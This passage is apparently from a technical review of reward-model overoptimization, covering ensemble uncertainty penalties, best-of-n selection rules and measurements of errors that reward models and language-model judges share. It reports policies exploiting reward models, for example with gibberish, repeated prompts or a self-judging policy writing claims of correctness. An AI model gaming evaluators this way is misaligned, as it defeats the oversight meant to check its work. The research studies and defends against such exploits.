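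The same search found serious flaws in three leading open reward models. Human judges confirmed the mistake in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded some long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one rewarded some answers without punctuation. Exploits found for one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

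Strong reward models therefore make many mistakes that other strong models don't, and comparing the models can reveal these mistakes. The search can't measure how many mistakes the models share, because it looks only for responses on which two models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly.

They also compared ways of using disagreement when training a policy on human preferences. One method subtracted a tuned multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. Another added about 1,000 of the discovered exploits to the comparisons as rejected responses and retrained the reward model. With the retrained model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF, and training was more stable than with the penalty or the plain mean. The whole procedure used about three times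 as much compute as ordinary RLHF. In this test, disagreement was more useful for finding mistakes to correct than as a penalty.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* examines in more detail how disagreement relates to error, although its labels came from a language model rather than people. Its five-member ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of held-out comparisons where the variance of the members' predictions was lowest, and on 59.4% of the tenth where it was highest. But if you pick one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, the incorrect one has the higher variance only 67% of the time. A penalty based on this variance would therefore often fall on responses that the ensemble had judged correctly.

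The study also trained two policies, one to write responses that caused little disagreement in the ensemble and the other to write alternatives that caused as much as possible. Average variance rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the share of comparisons that the ensemble got wrong fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, possibly because the original responses were closer in quality and so harder to rank. Variance still helped to identify errors among the trained policies' own responses. But a rise in average disagreement during training doesn't by itself show that the reward model has become less accurate.

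Other ways of estimating uncertainty haven't clearly solved the problem. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles with other methods on recent models and found that none was consistently best. Among methods that keep the language model's features fixed, the choice of method mattered less than whether the features came from a model already trained to predict preferences. Larger reward models tended to be more overconfident.

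### Members from different model families

The pretraining runs in the T5 experiments differed only in random seed. An ensemble could instead combine models from different companies, with different architectures and training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such an ensemble would be more diverse. Reward models built on Llama tended to favor words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma tended to favor words about communion, such as care for others. More preference data could narrow the gap, but in one set of reward models it was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons.

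Even evaluators from different model families may share errors that a policy can exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average judgment of models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

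This experiment used no human preferences, but it has the advantage over the others that the correct answers are known. It tested only the average across evaluators. Most but not all of them accepted the faulty reasoning, so a rule that penalized disagreement might have done better. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which made the panel less independent than it looks.

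## Experiments that select the best of many responses

In a training run, the effect of an uncertainty penalty is hard to separate from the effects of the learning algorithm, its settings and when training stops. Best-of-n sampling avoids most of these complications because the policy stays fixed. The policy generates n responses to each prompt, and researchers can apply several selection rules to the same responses. For mathematics problems, researchers can check the selected answers against known solutions instead of relying on a gold model.

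Picking the best of many responses can cause overoptimization even though no weights change. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that the usual measures of a reward model's quality can miss this problem, because they average over responses that best-of-n would almost never pick. On average, the best of 512 responses ranks in the top 0.2% of what the policy would write, by the reward model's scores.

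### How far selection moves the policy

The KL divergence between the selected responses and the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.2 nats for n = 512 and 8.0 nats for n = 8,192. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a prompt has just two equally likely responses, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.7 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice, as with long answers.

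The bound applies to any rule that scores each response and picks the highest, whether or not the score includes an uncertainty penalty. Rules that choose among the same n long responses therefore move almost equally far from the reference policy, and any difference in accuracy comes from which responses they favor. The number of responses also works as a KL budget, because a developer who distrusts the reward model can limit drift by drawing fewer of them. A good penalty should therefore beat plain best-of-n both at the same n and when plain best-of-n uses its own best n.

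### A limit on the whole distribution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy π*. Up to constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

R · C(π*)/n + ε√n

where R is the range of rewards and, as before, C(π*) measures coverage (lower is better) and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by up to n, which magnifies rare errors. With R = 1, C(π*) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.2 for n = 100 and 1.0 for n = 10,000.

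No selection rule can guarantee a loss below a quarter of ε√C(π*), which in this example is about 0.008. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can fail to reach that rate even with the best choice of n, because its loss may shrink only as ε^(2/3). They propose a rule that picks at random, with weights that depend on the scores:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the responses is 1.
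3. Go through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its value of max(0, (r − λ)/β), and return the first one accepted.

Selecting responses this way approximates the policy that maximizes the average score minus a chi-squared penalty. Chi-squared preference optimization uses training for the same purpose.

Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, 500 score 0, 400 score 1, 99 score 3, and one exploit scores 10. Best-of-n returns the exploit every time. With β = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.41 and the new rule returns the exploit 1.9% of the time. Sampling under a KL penalty with the same β would return it more than 99.9% of the time. Drawing ten times as many responses in the same proportions leaves these percentages unchanged. In practice, though, the larger pool would include rarer exploits, and best-of-n would return them.

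The guarantee has the same property. Once n is somewhat larger than R/β, the loss is at most a constant times

ε√C(π*) + β · C(π*) + ε²/β

which doesn't depend on n. With the best β, which developers again don't know, this matches the lower limit up to a constant. Accuracy can still decline as n grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule with four language models and four reward models. They drew about 20,000 responses to each prompt and repeatedly sampled smaller pools from them. The table shows results for Mistral-7B with n = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on MATH, a harder set. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single response from the same model.

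| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | +4 | −12 | +10 | −20 |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +25 | +22 | +46 | +47 |
| Llama-based, 3B | +57 | +58 | +130 | +133 |
| ArmoRM | +53 | +64 | +91 | +102 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n was less accurate than a single response, and the chi-squared rule was slightly more accurate. With the strongest reward model, the chi-squared rule was less accurate than best-of-n. The other language models showed a similar pattern. Across 11 combinations of model and task, which also included college mathematics and chemistry questions, the chi-squared rule led in 10 with each of the two smaller reward models and trailed in 7 with each of the two larger ones. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the chi-squared rule,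 because Huang and colleagues used its best β but left best-of-n at a very large n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as the chi-squared rule.

They suspect that exact right-or-wrong scoring, which keeps these experiments clean, also hides some of the advantage by making the problem easier for best-of-n. If 10% of the reference policy's responses are correct, a policy that writes only those responses raises the probability of each one exactly tenfold. No response needs a much larger increase than the rest, so their theory predicts that best-of-n will be close to optimal.

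The rule can also be too cautious. On one GSM8K prompt, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so best-of-n would always succeed with enough samples. The chi-squared rule would still sometimes return a lower-scoring response, because it uses only the scores and can't distinguish a well-supported high score from an unsupported one.

### A limit on each response

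Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual responses instead. They adapt a method that reinforcement learning researchers use to encourage exploration, best known from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). In that method, a predictor network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network on the situations an agent has already met. Its errors tend to be small in familiar situations and large in new ones, so the agent receives a bonus for visiting places where the error is large. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty:

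1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes at its tenth layer, and keep them fixed.
2. Train a small network to predict those features from the prompt and response, using responses that the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems.
3. For each new response, compute α, the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
4. Select the response with the highest r − λα, after putting scores and errors on a common scale.

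The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model came from OpenAssistant. The tests used new GSM8K problems, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives percentage accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in brackets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
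| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

At n = 512, adding the penalty improved accuracy on all three tasks, with a gain of 9.6 points on GSM8K. The KL divergence was nearly the same with and without it, so the penalty led to better responses at about the same distance from the reference policy.

The penalty's advantage is smaller when the comparison is with the reward model alone at its best n. The advantage is 3.3 points on GSM8K, well outside the margin of error, but only 0.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BigBench-Hard, which could be chance. A developer who knew when to stop drawing responses would therefore gain clearly only on GSM8K, the task that supplied the penalty's training data. In practice the best n is hard to know, and the penalty makes a bad choice of n much less harmful.

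Yu and colleagues also compared their penalty with the chi-squared rule on GSM8K, and their penalty preserved accuracy better. They argue that a limit on the whole distribution, such as the chi-squared rule, is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly. Combining their penalty with either the chi-squared rule or soft best-of-n gave about the same stability as the penalty alone. Soft best-of-n, studied by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2026), favors high-scoring responses without always choosing the highest. The GSM8K experiment is the closest available comparison between a limit on each response and a limit on the whole distribution, but it covers only one task and a weak reward model.

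### Typical responses or reliable scores?

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the best selection rule ignored the reward model's score. An uncertainty penalty is supposed to show when to trust the score, but apparently it should never have been trusted on these benchmarks. Much of the gain may come from preferring typical responses.

At n = 1 all the rules return the same response, so the policy's baseline accuracy can't be much above the lowest peak in each column, which is 17.3% on BigBench-Hard. The penalty alone reached 22.1%, so picking the most typical response was better than picking one at random. Even on GSM8K, the best setting was λ = 0.8, on a scale from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). If the two weights add up to one, that setting counted the penalty four times as heavily as the score.

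In part, the penalty detects formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final answer to be on a line beginning with four hash signs. In one example, a long, wrong response without that line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone and 996th with the penalty. In another, a short, correct response with the line rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters these out. A few lines of code could also filter out responses in the wrong format. The penalty's sensitivity to format may explain how a network trained only on answers to grade-school mathematics problems could help on tasks outside mathematics.

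Other methods that favor typical answers work well too. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) resample the pool of responses many times and choose the answer that best-of-n returns most often. This beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 set-ups. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) selects by agreement among the responses and reports results at least as good as strong alternatives for every number of samples. Yu et al. didn't compare their penalty with majority voting or a simple format check, so it's unclear how much the penalty adds to either.

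Preferring typical answers fails when the policy's usual answer is wrong. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, majority voting still loses a fixed amount of reward no matter how many responses it draws, even if it weights the votes by an exact reward. Such a rule can make a policy more consistent, but it can't find the rare response that is much better than the rest, and finding that response is the main reason to draw hundreds.

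Using the reward model's features improves selection. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with the outputs of a randomly initialized network, as in the original exploration method, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. Familiarity therefore has to be measured with features relevant to the task. The size of the prediction error is a less principled measure, because it depends partly on the size of the predictor network. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses too well.

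### Familiar to the policy or to the reward model?

The predictor network was trained on the policy's responses, so its error measures how unusual a response is for the policy, not how far the response is from the comparisons that people labelled. Yu and colleagues use the policy's responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data and say that reusing the reward model's prompts would be ideal.

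This substitution can make the penalty too small or too large. If the policy often writes a kind of response that nobody has labelled, the predictor will treat it as familiar and the penalty will be small, even if the score is unreliable. If people have labelled thousands of excellent responses in a style the policy rarely uses, the penalty will be large even though the score is well supported. Like the distance penalty of Miao and colleagues, this penalty is closer to a KL budget than to an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

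The supporting theorem depends on the same distinction. It represents each response as a vector y drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is linear in y and depends only on directions within a small subspace V. The learned reward is also linear, agrees with the true reward inside V, and has an extra, spurious part outside V. The penalty approximates the distance from y to V. With a suitable λ and a wide enough network:

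- the expected true reward of the penalized choice exceeds that of best-of-n by at least a constant times √log n
- the share of the best achievable reward that the penalized choice misses shrinks to zero as n grows

By the usual argument for pessimism, the loss is roughly the penalty on the truly best response. This penalty doesn't grow with the number of responses, n, because true quality is independent of the spurious directions.

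These are strong assumptions, and Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction. Overoptimization in the usual sense can't occur in it. If the true and spurious parts of the score vary equally, best-of-n gets 71% of the best achievable true reward at every n, so its true reward keeps rising instead of falling as it did in the experiments.

The theorem also assumes that the predictor learned only from responses inside V, where the reward model is right. In the experiments, the predictor learned from the policy's responses, which in the theorem's model also extend outside V. A linear predictor trained on those responses would match the target in every direction the policy uses, and the penalty would vanish. The theorem therefore supports a penalty based on data for which the reward model is known to be accurate, which is not quite the penalty the experiments tested.

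### A policy that trains against the penalty

Selecting the best of 512 responses can make a response at most 512 times as likely, while training has no such limit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. In the simulations by Coste and colleagues, the uncertainty penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

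A policy in training would also adapt to the penalty. Updates would favor any response with a high score and a low prediction error, including bad responses whose features the predictor happens to get right. Such responses may be too rare to appear among 512 samples, but training could make them common.

Developers would then have to decide whether to keep the predictor fixed. If they did, more and more of the policy's responses, including the good ones, would count as unusual as the policy changed. If they kept retraining the predictor on the policy's latest responses, an exploit would stop counting as unusual once the policy wrote it often, and the penalty on it would disappear.

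## Measurements of errors that evaluators share

An ensemble penalty misses any error that all the members make, so its protection depends on how much of their error the members share. Researchers have measured this overlap in both kinds of evaluator covered here, reward models and language models that judge answers.

### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab split each evaluator's error into a shared part and an individual part. In the simplest version of their analysis, evaluator j gives a response the score

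r_j = r* + c + u_j

where r* is the true reward, c is an error that all the evaluators make, and u_j is an error that only evaluator j makes. These errors are independent of each other and average zero over the responses to a prompt. With J evaluators whose individual errors all have variance Var(u):

- the error of the mean score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores for one response, is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

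So averaging reduces only the individual error, and disagreement measures only that error. For example, two ensembles might each have four evaluators, with a total error variance of 1 per evaluator. If the evaluators in the first ensemble share 0.9 of that variance, the error of their mean has variance 0.93 and their expected disagreement is 0.08. If those in the second share only 0.1, the figures are 0.33 and 0.68, so the second ensemble is much more accurate even though its evaluators disagree more.

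The same result can be written in terms of ρ, the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. If each evaluator's error has variance σ², the error of the mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) = σ²/J_eff, where J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J_eff, the effective number of evaluators, is how many evaluators with independent errors would give an equally accurate average. Survey statisticians have long used this formula to correct for respondents who resemble each other.

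| Error correlation | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.4, going from ten evaluators to a hundred adds the equivalent of 0.3 of an evaluator.

Selecting the highest-scoring response increases the error that remains after averaging the evaluators' scores. If the error of the mean has variance v and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n sampling picks a response whose score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v · log n) on average. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and n = 512, this bound is 3.5 points for one evaluator and 2.8 for four, and it approaches 2.5 as more evaluators are added. For four evaluators with independent errors, it would be 1.8.

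Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar limit for policies trained with a KL penalty on the mean score of an ensemble. Suppose the ensemble has J members, each from an independent training run, and let r̄ be the average score over all possible runs. The gap between the policy's true reward and that of a policy trained on r̄ shrinks as 1/√J. If every run produces a model that overrates longer answers, r̄ overrates them too, and adding members doesn't remove the bias. The constant in front of 1/√J can also grow exponentially with 1/β, so a policy under a weak KL penalty might need an enormous ensemble to remove even the errors that members don't share.

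Their theorem covers the plain mean, but subtracting a penalty for disagreement wouldn't remove the bias either. As the ensemble grows, disagreement converges to the spread between training runs, and a bias common to all the runs doesn't increase that spread.

### Why scores alone can't reveal shared error

A developer might hope to find shared error with a better statistic than the variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the scores can do it:

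1. Write each score as r_j = r* + e_j, where e_j is evaluator j's whole error.
2. Choose any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. For example, h could be positive for long responses and negative for short ones.
3. Suppose that the true reward is really r* + h, and that evaluator j's error is really e_j − h.
4. The scores are the same as before, because (r* + h) + (e_j − h) = r* + e_j.

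The two descriptions imply different shared errors but identical scores, so no calculation that uses only the scores can show which description is correct.

When reward models all give longer summaries higher scores, for instance, the extra points are a shared error only if people don't value the length. The scores are the same either way, so only evidence about what people want can show whether the models are wrong.

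In the earlier example with three responses, the exploit, C, had a mean score of 6 and a true reward of −2, and its standard deviation of 2.5 gave it a penalty of 3.125. If the ensemble members shared the same error and so agreed about C, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty would fall to 0.045. With β = 1, the policy would then produce C 71% of the time and earn a true reward of −1.19, almost as bad as the −1.20 it earns with no uncertainty penalty.

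Multiplying the penalty by a constant doesn't solve the problem. To cancel C's 8-point error, the developer would have to subtract about 89 times the variance. That would also take 3.6 points from B, the real improvement, and rank B below the mediocre answer A. A larger multiplier can make up for shared error only if shared error tends to be large on the same responses as individual error.

### Outside evidence

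To estimate shared error, a developer needs an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. It might be new human judgments, a program that checks answers, or an evaluator kept out of the ensemble.

Anchors have errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show that these are easy to mistake for errors that evaluators share. If the anchor overrates a response by one point, every evaluator will seem to underrate it by one point. Independent noise in the anchor therefore adds its own variance to the measured error variance of the evaluators' mean score, but doesn't change how much the evaluators disagree with each other.

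Two anchors can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two measurements, which averages out the anchors' noise. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625 and each anchor had a noise variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

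Real anchors may not be independent, or even agree. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate anchors, which were held-out reward models from different families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Developers most need an anchor for open-ended prompts, because no program can check the answers.

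A useful guarantee can also require a lot of outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the selected response's error from measurements with two anchors, and tested it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of responses. The limit was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a usefully precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

Logic sometimes provides evidence of shared errors without labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of language models complementary claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error, whichever claim is true. This doesn't contradict the identification result, because the knowledge that exactly one claim is true comes from outside the scores.

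After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models marked true. It misses cases where both models mark the false claim true and its true complement false, because those answers are consistent. It would also be hard to apply to many human preferences, because "this summary is better" has no complement whose truth follows by logic.

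A small amount of outside evidence may help training considerably. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* rewarded policies with the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy was falling by the end of training, both for a policy trained against four different models and for one that was its own only evaluator. The policy that judged itself learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

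In further runs, the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of problems had true answers and declined only slightly when 1% did. A few known answers did more to prevent the collapse than three additional models. The mathematics setting favors outside evidence in this comparison, because each problem has one right answer and the evaluator only had to compare two numbers.

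### Audits of reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured shared error in an ensemble of four reward models. Two used DeBERTa, an older language model, and the other two used Gemma and Mistral. A reward model based on Llama served as the anchor. The effective number of evaluators was 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another. These values imply an average error correlation of a little over 0.5.

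The true number could be higher or lower. Noise in the single anchor looks like shared error and pushes the estimate down. But the anchor, a Llama model, may share some of the other models' mistakes, and comparing them with it can't reveal those mistakes.

Choosing the best of 32 responses with one of the DeBERTa models overstated quality by 1.19 and 1.27 points for the two language models. With all four reward models, the overstatement fell to 0.80 and 0.69. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The larger ensemble also contained different models, so its size may not explain all the improvement.

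A second audit avoided that problem by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on the same responses. A model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and Afrin and Shihab kept 120 of the problems for the final test. Selecting answers by the mean of all five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single reward model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Using the mean also reduced the overstatement of quality.

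The rule for combining scores made no detectable difference to quality. The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer from 32.

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 10.8% |

The difference between the mean and the penalized mean is one problem out of 120. This is weak evidence against penalties, because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the items, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer for any rule to select. A penalty could be moderately useful and still show no clear advantage in such a test.

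### Audits of language models as judges

Audits of general language models are much larger. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

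The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Differences in difficulty between items explained only 7% of the gap. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of it, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple majority on another. A test on pairs of responses, which is closer to what reward models do, gave an effective number of 2.0.

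The majority verdict of the nine judges was wrong 37% of the time when they disagreed at all and 9% of the time when they were unanimous. If their errors were independent, the second figure would be about 0.02%. A penalty on disagreement would therefore often apply where the majority was wrong, but it would miss a substantial number of errors.

Kohli estimates that panels of people have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. The comparison favors people because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct.

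Using many more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had an effective number of 2.0 to 2.2 on the same kinds of task. When the aim was instead to reproduce the full split of human opinion on each item, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

Errors also become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Having the same developer raised this rate by 2 points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13 points.

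Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

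Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the answer key they are scored against. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a benchmark of about 12,000 that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On a few of these, all or nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

Total shared error can fall even as the correlation between evaluators' errors rises. If the error variance halves from 1 to 0.5 while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the shared variance falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The individual variance falls faster, from 0.6 to 0.2, so disagreement reveals a smaller fraction of the remaining error. An uncertainty penalty may therefore be both less necessary and less useful with better evaluators.

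### When every evaluator is wrong

The effective number describes average accuracy, but training pushes a policy toward responses on which the whole ensemble fails. Correlations between pairs of evaluators don't determine how common those responses are, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves for three or more models.

The correlations between pairs of evaluators' errors do not determine how often all the evaluators are wrong at once. Suppose each of three evaluators is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent, so every pair has a correlation of zero. If all three are mutually independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of items. But if the number of wrong evaluators is always zero or two, they are never all wrong, and if it is always one or three, they are all wrong on 25% of items.

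Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The discrepancy grew with the number of models, as expected if every model fails on some problems for the same reason. All 18 models tested on difficult programming problems failed on the same 5 of 63.

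The task format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right when the question was multiple choice. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of these questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together on the open-ended tasks for which developers use reward models.

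Chen, Kim and colleagues mostly measured errors in answering questions, and Kohli measured errors in judging fixed items. None of them trained a policy against the evaluators. Evaluators will probably share more errors on responses that a policy has optimized for a high average score than on these samples, because averaging does not remove shared errors.

### Which kinds of diversity help?

Choosing evaluators from different model families lowers the correlation between their errors. The last two rows of this table cover probes, simple classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

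| Audit | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The reductions are consistent but small. In Kohli's audit, the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

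Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation may hardly matter. If two evaluators each accept a fraction p of false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two evaluators each have an error rate of p = 0.20, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering p to 0.17 reduces it slightly more, to 8.0%. Pairing models from different families changed the measured share from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic probes. A developer who accepts a less accurate evaluator to gain variety can easily end up with more shared mistakes.

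Variety helps when evaluators are of similar quality. Chen compared votes among three models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best single model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers, and the vote among different models was more accurate by 2.7 points on average. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the vote was usually less accurate than the best member alone.

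Choosing evaluators by their measured errors may work better than choosing them by their makers. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25 to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges had mostly repeated the mistakes of those that stayed. Finding such swaps requires labeled data. Li and colleagues also construct a case in which a more diverse panel has a larger error.

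Changing how a model reaches its verdict does little to make its errors independent of other models' errors. In Kohli's study, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Gorbett and colleagues' probes made fewer mistakes than the models' written answers, but the probes' errors were at least as correlated. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, a different network architecture, may not make errors independent either.

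The best evidence on how pretraining contributes to the errors reward models share is still the partial improvement that Eisenstein and colleagues got from separate pretraining runs. None of the audits described here varies the people who supply the comparisons while holding the models fixed, so how much labelers' biases contribute to shared error remains unmeasured.

A program that compares an answer with a known solution probably provides the most independent evidence. Confident wording and long explanations shouldn't affect its result, so its mistakes should have little in common with a reward model's. But it covers only tasks with checkable answers, and it can be uninformative even there. When Afrin and Shihab tried to use unit tests as an anchor for programming problems, none of the generated programs passed, so the tests couldn't distinguish a nearly correct program from a useless one.

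## Large training runs and reward models that are updated

Some developers train with no KL penalty when a program can check every answer. Developers who use a learned reward have more reason to limit drift, but they publish little about how they do it.

### Training without a KL term

*DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known solution and −1 otherwise. A model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point, so the developers considered a penalty on that distance unnecessary. Their model scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. An earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base scored 47 after twice as many training steps.

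*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used a reward based only on whether answers were correct, with no KL term. Training was stable for models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *UloRL* (2025) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follow the same practice.

These runs show that training can succeed without a KL term, but they don't measure how much removing it helps. The *DAPO* report attributes its improvement in score from 30 to 50 to five other changes. Its method also clips updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% on any one batch. Clipping limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far. A token that became 28% more likely on each of 20 batches would end up about 139 times as likely.

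Both teams also chose problems that their programs could check reliably. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions. The *DAPO* team rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new problem was a + b + c. In effect, they limited training to tasks where the reward was accurate, so they had less need to restrict the policy.

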